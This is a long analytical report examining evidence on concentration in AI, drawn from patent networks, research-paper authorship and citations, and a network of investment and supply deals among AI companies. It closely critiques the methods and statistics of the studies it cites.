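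Citations also determined which owners entered the network, so the curve describes inequality only among those that were already highly cited. Patents from 2020 have had four more years to collect citations than patents from 2024, which favours companies that were active early in the period, so the result is not a reliable ranking of who matters in AI now. The curve is reasonable evidence that influence is uneven among the most-cited owners, but rather weak evidence that AI is more uneven than other fields.

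### What counts as an AI patent

No patent office has a single category for AI. Emer and colleagues followed a list published in 2019 by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. Their overview of the classes covers computer vision, augmented reality, head-mounted displays, biometrics, control systems, language and speech, but omits G06N 3 and G06N 20, the classes for neural networks and machine learning. *The network advantage* (2026), which examines how scientific knowledge from other regions affects AI patenting, includes the neural-network codes in its search list.

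If the overview is complete, an invention that improves neural networks in general would enter the data only when its owner also filed it under an application such as speech recognition. That would over-represent makers of phones, cameras and industrial equipment in the network. Patent offices have since moved several of the listed classes, including those for image recognition and text processing, to new codes. A search by the old codes can miss recent patents unless the database maps the old codes to the new ones.

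Other methods give very different totals. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise AI patents from their text and counted about 1.3 million granted by the American and Chinese patent offices between 2010 and 2023. For the same years, Santarlasci and colleagues could link about 414,000 patents worldwide to owners, using a dataset built from keywords and patent classes.

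Fang and colleagues argue that their method is far more accurate than the American patent office's own AI dataset. They report that only 40.5% of the patents the office's model labels as AI are AI patents, and that it identifies only 37.5% of all true AI patents. Their own model scores 97.0% and 91.3% on the same two measures when applied to test examples. However, those examples came from the same hand-labelled collection as the training data, which contains patents chosen as clear examples of AI or non-AI. Accuracy could be much lower on the millions of borderline patents outside that collection.

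Their ranking of AI patent owners in the United States begins with IBM, Microsoft, Canon and Google, in that order. Canon's high rank is reasonable, since it makes cameras and printers and the list includes image processing and goes back to 1976. But its position ahead of Google shows that the ranking doesn't measure who builds the most capable AI.

### Patent counts for frontier developers

Frontier developers differ enormously in how much they patent.

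| Company | US patent applications, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| IBM | 460 |
| Nvidia | 401 |
| Qualcomm | 300 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

The figures for the six largest come from *Inventing AI* by IFI Claims, a company that sells patent data. The rest come from Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), which also used IFI Claims' data. Worldwide, Samsung filed 2,162 AI patent applications, Huawei 1,822 and Google 1,672.

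In the United States, Samsung filed about 25 times as many patent applications as OpenAI and nearly 100 times as many as Anthropic, but nobody who follows the field would rank the three companies' models in that order. Google, however, is both near the top of the patent list and a frontier developer. Patents therefore fully reflect the work of some frontier developers and miss that of others, which is arguably worse for comparisons than missing all of them equally.

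Patent counts are a slightly better guide to who leads in AI when they cover only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. IFI Claims ranks Google first in that category, both worldwide and in the United States, with Samsung fifth. But SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, is now the largest holder of generative-AI patents, according to *An explosion of GenAI patent filings* (2026), a summary of WIPO data by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. SoftBank is much better known for investing in AI companies than for building leading models. Tencent, the insurer Ping An and Baidu are also among the largest holders.

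Such rankings can change quickly. In 2024 and 2025, patent offices published over 56,000 generative-AI patent families, more than in the previous ten years combined. A patent family is the set of applications, often in several countries, for one invention. As Loeb & Loeb note, applications can stay unpublished for up to 18 months, so even the latest totals are probably too low.

OpenAI's patent total depends heavily on how patents are counted. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* reports 35 filings worldwide as of late 2025, while *OpenAI Patents*, by the patent-analysis company GreyB, reports 140. The two may differ because WIPO covers only generative AI, or because one counts inventions and the other counts each country's patent separately. Counting by country rather than by invention makes a large difference for Anthropic. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* lists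 61 patents and applications in September 2025, but they belong to only 18 families, or groups of filings for the same invention. Even the higher figures are tiny compared with the thousands held by Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent.

### Secrecy and other reasons not to patent

OpenAI's patents also leave out most of what makes its models good. WIPO describes them as covering product features, such as ways to edit text or generate images and code, rather than the design of the underlying models. One patent covers an automatic 50% discount for customers who reuse the same input. PatentVest, another patent-analysis company, found no OpenAI patents on model architecture, pre-training recipes (pre-training is the long first stage of training on huge amounts of data) or alignment methods.

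According to PatentVest, OpenAI filed no patent applications before the middle of 2022, and its older patents came with a company it bought. It had already released GPT-3, the language model that first made it famous outside the field. A patent network from that time would have shown OpenAI as a newcomer or left it out, even though its competitors were rushing to copy its work.

Trade secrecy is an obvious explanation. A patent gives its owner the right to sue anyone who copies the invention, but the application has to describe the invention, and rivals can read it. A competitor that copies a training method uses it inside its own data centre, where copying is very hard to detect. A company that patents a training method therefore reveals it to rivals and gets little protection in return.

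There is little direct evidence of secrecy, and nobody has a count of undisclosed inventions. A representative of IFI Claims told Axios that AI companies' strategies range from large patent portfolios to a few defensive patents to "leaning more heavily on trade secrets". This is an informed opinion from someone who sees the filings, not a measurement.

Low patent numbers can have other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies, and large portfolios take time to build. GreyB reports that OpenAI's applications rose from 7 in 2022 to 26 in 2023 and 42 in 2024. Some companies prefer publishing to patenting. hi-tech.ua's *Google overtakes IBM in number of AI patents* attributes Meta's absence from the leading filers of generative-AI patents to its focus on open source. It also reports that OpenAI intends to use its patents only for defence. Patent data don't distinguish inventions that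 a company releases openly from those it keeps secret, although the two have opposite effects on who can build strong AI.

### Do subsidies inflate China's numbers?

China has far more AI patents than any other country. Santarlasci and colleagues count 220,463 granted to Chinese owners between 2010 and 2023, compared with 80,371 for the United States, 38,054 for South Korea, 36,436 for Japan and 16,689 for the whole European Union. The highest-ranked European company, the Dutch firm Philips, is 60th. American patents receive more citations, so the United States leads on influence.

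Critics have long argued that Chinese subsidies and official targets reward the number of patents rather than their quality. If so, these incentives could partly explain why Chinese hubs are prominent in the co-ownership network, although limiting the network to the 500 most cited owners should filter out many worthless patents.

To test the criticism, Fang and colleagues estimated each patent's value from how the owner's share price moved around the time the patent became public. In every branch of AI they examined, listed Chinese companies' AI patents were worth more than the same companies' other patents. They think this is hard to reconcile with the claim that subsidies alone drive the patenting.

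The share-price evidence does count against the most extreme criticism, that the patents are worthless. But shareholders benefit from subsidies, so a share price could rise because of the subsidy itself. The evidence also compares AI patents with other Chinese patents, and subsidies may have inflated both. Universities and unlisted companies, which own a large proportion of China's AI patents, have no share price.

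Fang and colleagues looked at how these owners cite one another's patents. They took the share of private Chinese companies' citations that goes to each type of owner, divided it by that type's share of all patents, and scaled the results to add up to 1. For AI patents, other private companies score 0.467, state-owned companies 0.321 and research institutions, including universities, 0.212. The last two add up to 0.533, so they conclude that private companies are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on those of other private companies.

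That conclusion doesn't follow. With three types of owner, a company that cited patents without regard to their owner would score one third for each, and the two state-sector scores would total 0.667. They actually total 0.533. Per available patent, private companies cite other private companies about 1.5 times as often as state-owned ones, and 2.2 times as often as research institutions. State-sector patents get a fair number of citations from companies with no obvious reason to favour them, so they are probably not worthless. But the data suggest a preference for private inventions, the opposite of what the researchers report.

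Citations between China and the United States are a better guide to who leads in AI than patent totals. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. Fang and colleagues adjusted for the number of patents available to cite, so China's larger output doesn't explain the difference. This suggests that up to 2023 China depended more on American AI than the United States did on Chinese AI.

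### Concentration of ownership worldwide

Patents can also show how concentrated ownership is. Of the roughly 414,000 patents that Santarlasci and colleagues linked to owners, IBM holds about 2% and the twenty largest owners together hold about 14%. Six of the twenty are Chinese universities. Multinational companies make up 23% of the owners but hold 56% of the patents.

The shares are larger within single industries. In a typical industry, the five largest owners hold between a quarter and a third of the AI patents, and in some they hold more than 80%. Santarlasci and colleagues suggest that the most concentrated industries are technically demanding ones such as semiconductors or defence. Others may appear concentrated because they have few patents. The category for households that employ staff, for example, has only three owners and four patents, so the top-five share is necessarily 100%.

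Whether AI patents are becoming more concentrated depends on the measure. Fang and colleagues found that in the United States, the share of each year's AI patents that went to the top 1% of owners rose from the early 1990s to a peak of just over 50% in the mid-2010s. The share of the ten largest owners, however, has declined slightly since about 2016. The two measures diverge in the same way in China.

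The top 1% of patent owners can gain share while the top ten lose it because the number of owners has grown. With 1,000 owners, the top 1% is ten organisations; with 10,000, it is a hundred. Its share can therefore rise as smaller owners enter the field, even if no organisation has grown. Fang and colleagues call the pattern "winner-take-most" and point out that patents outside AI show no similar divergence, but that could be because of how fast new owners have arrived in AI. For someone who fears control by a few organisations, the share of the top ten is more relevant, and it has been falling.

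Santarlasci and colleagues also describe a "core-periphery structure" among countries, but they use the term for similarity between countries' patents rather than ties between the countries. They compared how each country's AI patents are distributed over technical classes, with 1 for identical distributions and 0 for no overlap. Two countries could therefore score 1 even if their inventors had no contact. The average pair of countries scores 0.34. China and the United States score 0.78 with each other, and each of the other leading countries scores above 0.6 with both.

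### Where patents are the better evidence

Patents are still useful for comparing organisations that do patent. They are public, and they record owners, inventors and dates in a similar form across countries and decades. Unlike a press release about a partnership, a patent costs a meaningful amount of money and an examiner has to accept it. A researcher in 2026 can use patents to compare Samsung with Huawei over fifteen years, which is impossible with the companies' unpublished research.

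Patents are also the best record of AI outside the companies that train large models. Santarlasci and colleagues found owners of AI patents in nearly every part of the economy, from farming to health care. Manufacturers hold 23% of these patents. Among manufacturers with AI patents, about 5% make motor vehicles, but they own 16% of the group's AI patents, a share the researchers link to autonomous driving. Much of this technology consists of specialised systems for steering vehicles, inspecting goods or balancing a power grid, so frontier developers' products would give a poor picture of who controls it.

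In these industries a patent can give its owner direct power over competitors, because the owner can ask a court to stop them from selling products that use the invention, or charge them for permission. If five companies own most of the patents on a necessary part of an autonomous car, a newcomer has to negotiate with them or find another design. An organisation that co-owns a patent with a hub may also need the hub's consent to license the invention to anyone else, depending on national law and their contract.

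## Do a few companies sit at the centre of AI research papers?

Some AI companies that seldom patent still publish research, so papers show some of the work that patents miss. A paper lists its authors' employers, often names its funders, and cites the research it builds on. Company-funded papers are cited more than others, but universities still produce most AI papers, and no single company comes close to dominating.

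### Who writes AI papers

During the 2010s companies hired a growing share of the people who do AI research. In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went to industry and 41.6% to academia. By 2022 the figures were 70.7% and 20.0%, according to Stanford AI Index data cited in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026). The most successful young academics seem especially likely to leave. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published on Schneier on Security, reports an estimate from a model based on nearly seven million papers that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

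Companies' share of AI research papers has hardly changed in recent years. Chesterman (2026) writes that private laboratories have replaced universities as the main place where AI research is done, which may be true of staff and equipment.

The newest figures come from *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026), which covers about 127,000 papers posted between 2021 and 2025 to the AI category of arXiv, the main server for preprints (papers posted before or without peer review). The researchers took each author's affiliation from an open catalogue of research or from the paper itself. A language model labelled each paper academic, industry, mixed (at least one author from each) or unknown. If it found no institution, it used e-mail addresses, counting .edu and .gov as academic and .com and .ai as industry, so the academic group includes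 government laboratories. The researchers checked 100 papers by hand and found that 93 were labelled correctly.

More than a third of the 2025 papers remained unknown. To correct for this, Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 unknown papers from each year and assigned the rest in the same proportions. The table gives shares calculated from their corrected counts.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
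| Academic authors only | 64% | 65% | 68% | 65% | 64% |
| Mixed | 27% | 27% | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Company authors only | 9% | 9% | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| All papers | 12,519 | 14,804 | 21,847 | 33,061 | 44,832 |

Companies took part in about 36% of the papers in both 2021 and 2025, although the number of papers more than tripled. The small changes in between mean little, because a sample of 50 papers leaves a wide margin of error. In 2025, for example, the true share of mixed papers could plausibly be from 23% to 32%.

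If most new PhDs go to companies and companies' share of papers stays flat, many of those graduates are presumably building products or doing research that their employers don't publish.

### What a collaboration index below 1 means

Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether universities and companies write together less than one would expect. Their **normalised collaboration index** divides the observed share of mixed papers in a month by the share that would occur if authors teamed up at random:

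NCI = R_obs / R_exp.

To find the expected share, they first estimate what fraction of all authors are academic, p_A, and what fraction work for companies, p_I. A random team of k authors is mixed unless everyone in it comes from the same side, so the chance is

P(k) = 1 − p_Aᵏ − p_Iᵏ.

Their own formula has another term for authors of unknown type, but it is zero because they define p_A and p_I to add to 1. R_exp is the average of P(k) over the month's papers. Their author counts imply that p_A is about 0.72 and p_I about 0.28. A random pair of authors would then be mixed 40% of the time and a random team of five 80% of the time.

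In a typical month the index is between 0.23 and 0.37, and it never reaches 1. Maganur and Kejriwal suggest that the boom in generative AI may be reinforcing "institutional silos".

This is too strong a conclusion to draw from the number. Academics mostly write with their own students and with colleagues in the same building, and company researchers mostly write with their own teams. An index that sorted AI authors into Europeans and Americans would almost certainly also be far below 1. A low value confirms the already accepted point that people's employers affect whom they write with. Comparing it with the same index for biology, or for AI in 2005, would be much more informative, but Maganur and Kejriwal compare only branches of computer science. The median is 0.29 in language research, 0.27 in machine learning and 0.21 in human-computer interaction, and only the last of these shows a rising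 trend.

Two features of the calculation also push the index down. First, it counts unknown papers in the monthly total but never as mixed. Correcting for this raises typical values to between 0.33 and 0.47. Second, the average team grew from 4.4 to 5.5 authors between 2021 and 2025, which raises the expected share of mixed papers, so the index falls even if companies and universities write the same proportion of papers together as before.

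Company researchers who publish usually write with academics. By the corrected counts, about 76% of the 2025 papers with a company author also had an academic author, whereas only 30% of the papers with an academic author also had a company author. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, found that 15.5% of about 9,250 AI papers with public code had both company and academic authors and 5.1% had only company authors. Three quarters of the papers with company authors were therefore joint work, nearly the same share as in the corrected counts.

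These figures pool all companies, from Google to the smallest start-up, so they can't show whether universities' ties lead to a few hubs.

### How large the largest companies are

The broadest count for individual companies is in *The knowledge base of Big Tech*, by Mendonça, Silva and Damásio. They found 52,745 journal and conference papers published up to 2023 with an author from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google or Microsoft. Most also had academic co-authors.

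Google published 1,323 papers in 2023, its highest total. Even if all of them had been about AI, they would equal only 6% of the preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal collected for that year. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different kinds of paper, but it rules out anything close to a majority for Google. Google and Microsoft have written more than 500 papers together, but no other pair among the five companies has written many more than 150. Within the main subjects, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the five companies' output, a measure of concentration, fell between 2010 and 2022 because Amazon and Facebook began to publish more.

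AI research is far less concentrated by number of papers than public discussion suggests. Citations are a better measure of whether a few companies are central, because a company can publish only a few papers and still have them widely used.

### Do company-funded papers get more attention?

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) sorted 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences up to 2022 by the funders acknowledged in each paper.

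| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public bodies and non-profits | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None declared | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical company-funded paper has about twice as many citations as a publicly funded one, but it is less clear what this difference means. Despite the title, the company-funded group covers all commercial funders that the researchers could identify. It may also leave out much of the big companies' own research, because an employee who writes a paper on a Google salary has no grant to acknowledge, and the paper could easily end up under "none declared". The table may therefore reflect the work of academics who win company money more than the work of company laboratories. Companies can also choose to fund academics who are already well known.

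Some of the paper's other results are weaker than they look. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, against 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of those without funding. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers have an h-index of 570, which means that 570 of them have at least 570 citations each. Publicly funded papers have an h-index of 893, so they need 893 citations to count as high-impact, while company-funded papers need only 570. The h-index also grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this measure favours small groups, and the company-funded group is by far the smallest.

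They also say that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. But 0.133 is the correlation, which has to be squared to give the share of variation. The type of funding therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation, which makes it a poor predictor of how many citations a paper will get.

Their results don't support the title's claim about insularity. They measured the share of each group's citations that goes to company-funded papers and compared it with the average of the three groups. The share for company-funded papers is 2 percentage points above that average, which includes them, and 3 points above the average of the other two groups. But publicly funded and unfunded papers favour their own kind by more. This may be partly because the larger groups have more papers of their own to cite. Still, nothing here suggests that company-funded research is unusually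 closed.

A citation network of the whole field is better evidence of a centre. Warsaw University of Technology's *Large corporations or academia* describes a network of 160,000 AI papers linked by their citations. According to Gnewuch and Ruas's summary, papers with authors from the largest technology companies were cited disproportionately often, and the most influential work came from collaborations between companies and universities. This supports the view that large companies are central to what AI researchers read.

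A company's papers can be widely read without giving it much power. Many citations go to tools such as PyTorch, Meta's software library for building and training models. A university that relies on PyTorch depends on something Meta made, but the code is public, so the university could keep using it if Meta stopped developing it.

### Rikap's corporate innovation systems

The economist Cecilia Rikap thinks the important question is who profits from shared research. With Bengt-Åke Lundvall, she developed the idea of a **corporate innovation system**, in which one dominant firm organises a network of companies, universities and laboratories for its own benefit. The firm sets the general direction and the results it wants. Its partners keep some freedom in how they work, and bear part of the risk that the research fails. The firm turns the joint results into assets that it alone controls. Rikap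 and Lundvall (2022), in *Big tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, call this "knowledge predation". They support the claim by comparing how often Google, Amazon and Microsoft do research with others and how often they share the patents.

Lundvall and Rikap (2022), in *China's catching-up in artificial intelligence*, extend the argument to Alibaba and Tencent. They took each company's papers from Web of Science, a large index of research, and listed the co-authors' organisations.

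| Company | Papers up to 2019 | Partner organisations | Papers with a partner from the other country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 17,405 | 4,025 | 23.6% |
| Google | 6,447 | 3,397 | 5.4% |
| Amazon | 824 | 766 | 8.7% |
| Alibaba | 685 | 427 | 37.1% |
| Tencent | 643 | 366 | 29.7% |

"The other country" means China for the American companies and the United States for the Chinese ones. Between 2014 and 2019, the University of California was the most frequent partner of each of the three American companies, while Alibaba and Tencent worked mostly with Chinese universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Microsoft was among the ten most frequent partners of Google, Amazon and Alibaba.

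Microsoft and Google are clearly hubs, with thousands of partners each. However, Lundvall and Rikap started from the companies' own papers, so each company is bound to be at the centre of its network. The University of California might well have more partners than any of these companies, and nobody would say that it runs a predatory innovation system. The papers also cover every subject, not only AI, although machine learning and neural networks are among their most common terms.

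Facebook is missing from this data. Mendonça and colleagues note that Rikap later used papers from AI conferences to study the company alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Varieties of corporate innovation systems*, Rikap (2024) finds that the four companies behave quite differently. Microsoft works with many Chinese organisations and even with direct competitors. Amazon takes in as much knowledge as it can and shares little. Facebook has the narrowest network, with a focus on applications. Google acts most like a university and has a central place in fundamental research.

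### Does the evidence show capture?

Rikap's argument holds only if the dominant firm steers the research and keeps most of the return. Co-authorship data alone can't establish either condition.

Her evidence on returns is mainly the absence of joint patents. Alibaba and Zhejiang University developed a video-editing tool together and agreed to set up a joint research institute, but by May 2021 they had not applied for any joint patents. Lundvall and Rikap treat this as typical of how large technology companies keep the results. They may be right, but companies also have ordinary legal reasons to avoid joint ownership, as the American patent data suggested, and the university may have received money, equipment or patents of its own in exchange. Counting joint patents misses what partners earn from joint work in other ways, such as through start-ups, licences or their own patents, and the argument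 would be much weaker if those returns were comparable to the companies' own.

Google is at the centre of the research network, but it is a difficult case for the theory because Rikap herself writes that its methods of capturing returns are "not translating into clear business advantages". The best-known example is the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that became Google's most serious competition.

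There is some support for Rikap's claim that companies steer university research. Houssard found that papers by mixed teams of company and academic authors cover much the same topics as papers by companies alone, and that papers with any company author cover a narrower range than purely academic ones. If one company author is enough to shift the topic, companies have real influence over what universities study. But academics who already work on topics that interest companies are also the most likely to collaborate with them. Separating the two explanations would require following the same academics before and after their first paper with a company. If their topics didn't change, that would count against Rikap's claim.

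Author order is a weaker clue. In many sciences, the last author led the project. Alibaba has the last author on 56% of its papers and Tencent on 51%, so outside partners are last on nearly half. When a co-author is based outside China, the figures drop to 45% and 37%. Partners who lead this much of the work don't seem very subordinate, though they could still lose the profits.

Zhao and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation. They studied language-processing research from 2000 to 2022, comparing the methods, tools and datasets mentioned in academic and company papers, how similar the texts are, and which side cites which. The two sides grew more alike, particularly after major technical changes, and knowledge flowed more evenly between them. Joint papers plausibly help, because anyone can read them, including the company's competitors. But two groups can also become more alike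 because one follows the other, and Zhao and colleagues find that academia's dominance weakened during the technical changes.

Companies may also be central because their research is good. In Houssard's sample, mixed teams had more citations and more popular code than other teams. Good researchers, more computing power and a famous name could each explain this result, and none of these studies separates their effects. The evidence so far that large companies influence AI research is fairly strong, much stronger than the evidence that they capture most of its value.

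### If frontier developers publish less

Papers show a company's position only while it keeps publishing, and most of the large companies did so up to 2023. Mendonça and colleagues found that Amazon, Apple and Google all published more in 2023 than in any earlier year, while Microsoft's output peaked in 2013. Facebook's output fell from more than 600 papers in 2021 to roughly its mid-2010s level in 2022, a year of heavy layoffs. In Maganur and Kejriwal's corrected data, preprints with only company authors rose from 1,131 in 2021 to 3,911 in 2025, in line with growth in the field as a whole.

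Where companies publish may be changing. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the company-funded share of conference papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suspect that companies are turning to their own channels, and point out that Meta released its Llama report only as a preprint and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. A fall of two percentage points over two years is weak evidence of a trend. Houssard's figures are more striking, with only 4.7% of company-only papers formally published after appearing as preprints, compared with 14.3% of mixed papers and 23.2% of academic ones. Studies that exclude preprints, such as the one by Mendonça and colleagues, will therefore miss a lot of company research.

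These studies don't settle whether frontier developers have become more secretive. They mostly count papers by all companies, or by large technology companies that do many things besides training frontier models. They also count every paper equally, so a developer's total could rise because it published more about safety tests and medical applications, even if it no longer explained how it trains its best model. A better measure would record, for each major model, what its developer disclosed about the design, the training data and the computing used.

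If frontier developers do publish less, their ties will disappear from co-authorship networks, and AI research will look more academic and less concentrated than it is, just as the most capable systems become harder to study. Citation counts will change much more slowly, because older papers such as the Transformer paper keep collecting citations for years. A company could therefore stop publishing important work and still look central by that measure.

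Chesterman argues that as frontier models become more proprietary, universities find it harder to examine them, reproduce results or challenge developers' claims. A university laboratory that studies a closed model through paid access depends heavily on the developer, which can change the price or withdraw the model. A co-authorship network will not show a tie between them unless they write a paper together.

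## What do investments, partnerships and supply deals show?

Cen and colleagues built a network of business deals in AI. Such a network can include a university that pays to use a closed model, or a developer that rents another company's data centre. A few famous companies are at the centre of the network, but the researchers searched for them by name, so it takes some work to separate their real importance from the effect of the search.

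### From web pages to ties

The researchers ran eight Google searches for each of their 36 developers for each month since November 2022. They combined the developer's name with words such as "partnership" and "alliance", or "investment" and "acquisition", first across the whole web and then on three business and technology news sites. The searches could return at most 60 pages per developer per month. The researchers ran a language model on each page twice to list the pairs of organisations the page linked, with the type of relationship, its direction, and whether it was established, proposed or over.

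This produced over 13,000 documents. Cen and colleagues removed unsuitable relationships, such as those that had ended, which left 15,406 different names. They then merged names that belong to one company, so that DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google. This reduced the list to about 9,700 organisations. Finally, they dropped those that appeared fewer than three times, leaving 4,520 actors, including some governments, and 37,472 ties.

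The language model seems fairly accurate. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against their sources and found 45 correct and one wrong about whether the deal was final. They couldn't verify the other four. The test doesn't measure how many relationships the model missed.

This network also counts lawsuits, regulation and security incidents as ties. For example, a letter in which Disney accused Google of copyright infringement links the two companies. The main rankings exclude such ties.

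A relationship also counts again in every month that a document describes it. Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment tie in all 48 months, a partnership tie in 47 and a supply tie in 39, for a total of 134 ties. The patent network has the opposite problem, because forty joint patents count the same as one. About 80% of the monthly ties are each based on a single document, so the totals depend on both how much business a company does and how often people write about it.

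### The organisations with the most ties

| | Degree | PageRank | Betweenness | Organisations within two steps downstream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 1,345 | 0.044 | 0.163 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.044 | 0.120 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.034 | 0.115 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 1,660 |
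| Meta | 488 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 1,568 |

An organisation's degree is the number of ties leading into it plus the number leading out. The researchers record each partnership as one tie in each direction, so a single partner can add two to the total, and Google, with a degree of 1,345, has fewer than 1,345 partners.

An organisation's betweenness is the share of the shortest routes between other organisations that pass through it. Google is on about 16% of these routes, which makes it the most important broker in the network.

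PageRank, a measure from web search, is the share of time someone would spend at an organisation if they wandered along the arrows between organisations and occasionally jumped to a random one. The arrows run from suppliers of money, chips or models to the recipients, so a high score probably reflects what an organisation receives. That would explain why OpenAI comes first, and why Amazon, which supplies a great deal of computing, scores so low.

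The last column counts an organisation's customers and its customers' customers. It does a poor job of distinguishing between the companies, because one tie to a hub adds all the hub's customers. Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, has a quarter of Nvidia's ties but reaches 1,419 organisations.

Cen and colleagues list the fifteen organisations with the highest degree, and all fifteen are among the 36 names they searched for. The fifteen in a second list, which covers only supply ties, are also among those 36. Snowflake, another data-software company, ranks eighth in the main list, and the researchers searched for it by name 384 times. They never searched by name for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it isn't on either list.

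The rankings are still useful for comparing the 36 with each other, because each got the same number of searches with the same limit on results. The search design can't explain why Google has six times the degree of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although press attention might. Comparisons between one of the 36 and anyone else mean very little.

### Suppliers at the top of the chain

Because most of these ties have a direction, researchers can ask who supplies whom, which joint patents and papers can't show. Cen and colleagues use a method called SpringRank, which treats every tie as a spring that tries to hold the supplier one unit above its customer. It chooses the scores s that strain the springs least, by minimising

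½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)²,

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of ties from supplier i to customer j. If a chipmaker supplies a cloud company and the cloud company supplies a developer, their scores are exactly one apart and nothing is strained. If the developer also supplies the chipmaker, no ranking fits, and all three end up level.

On supply ties, the highest scores belong to TSMC (1.60), the chip designer Groq (1.41), three companies that rent out data centres (Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN) and the chip designer Broadcom (1.14). The lowest scores belong to buyers: the United States (−0.79), India, American federal agencies, the American military and Uber. None of the top six was among the 36 search names, so this result is much less exposed to search bias than the ranking by degree is.

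A high score doesn't mean a company is large or important, though. Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN run largely on Nvidia's chips, yet Nvidia scores lower than all three. Nvidia is also a prominent customer, which lowers its score, whereas journalists rarely report what small data-centre companies buy.

Counting only the supply of models changes the order. Together AI, which mostly sells access to open-weight models that others trained, comes first, followed by Amazon and Nvidia. The American military and Apple are at the bottom. Being upstream in this ranking means selling access to models, which a company can do without training any.

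### Overlapping blocs

The researchers also looked for clusters with the Louvain algorithm, a fast way to find a division with high modularity. The largest clusters have recognisable leaders:

| Actors | Some of the members |
| --- | --- |
| 599 | Databricks, Together AI, the start-up investor Y Combinator |
| 513 | Google, Apple, the search company Perplexity |
| 501 | Nvidia, Intel, Cisco, Dell |
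| 463 | OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle, SoftBank |
| 430 | Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir, American federal agencies |
| 386 | the French developer Mistral AI, several venture-capital firms, Samsung |
| 346 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, the United States |

The United States is probably in the Chinese cluster because of regulation. The network links it to China in 30 different months, and the ties are about rules rather than business.

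These clusters are far less separate than the national clusters in patents. Here, 55.4% of ties run between clusters, compared with about 8% for AI patent owners. The algorithm puts Google and Anthropic in different clusters, even though documents link them in 44 months and show investment ties in 40 of those. A slightly different run might put them together.

Google has ties to 574 organisations outside its own cluster, OpenAI to 496 and Microsoft to 459. In computing and hardware, Nvidia has 165 such partners, more than three times as many as AMD, which is second with 48. In models, the leaders are closer together, with 213 for OpenAI, 177 for Google and 168 for Anthropic. So the same few companies connect most parts of the network, and a serious failure at one of them would affect several clusters at once.

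### How much concentration comes from the search?

For their measures of concentration, Cen and colleagues kept only established ties between companies.

| Type of tie | Companies | Gini | Share of top 10% | HHI | Equal-sized actors (1/HHI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 40 |
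| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |

Compute and hardware is the most concentrated by every measure, and models come second. Data has the lowest Gini coefficient, but it is more concentrated than the network as a whole by the HHI, because it has far fewer companies.

The researchers compare the figure for models, 28, with the 36 developers they searched for. Because 28 is lower, they conclude that the supply of models is fairly concentrated and that their coverage is good. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a search that missed half of every company's ties would leave the shares, and therefore the HHI, unchanged.

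The number 36 still helps show what HHI the search could produce by itself. Suppose the 36 developers were equally important and each had the same number of ties, all with organisations that had no other partners. The partners would hold half of the tie-ends, so each developer would hold 1/72, and the HHI would be about 36 × (1/72)² = 1/144. If the developers dealt only with one another, it would be 1/36. A search for 36 equally important companies could therefore give an HHI equivalent to anything from 36 to 144 equal-sized actors.

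The figure for the whole network, 51, is within that range, so it isn't evidence that AI business is concentrated. The figures for models (28) and compute (18) are below the range, which requires developers to differ a lot in size or many of them to share the same partners. Either would be real concentration, at least in what the press reports.

Nvidia is the likely cause for hardware, with 238 ties about semiconductors, against 69 for AMD, 55 for Intel and 52 for TSMC. The data probably exaggerate the gap, because the researchers searched for Nvidia but not the other three. Searching for 36 chipmakers the same way would show how large the exaggeration is.

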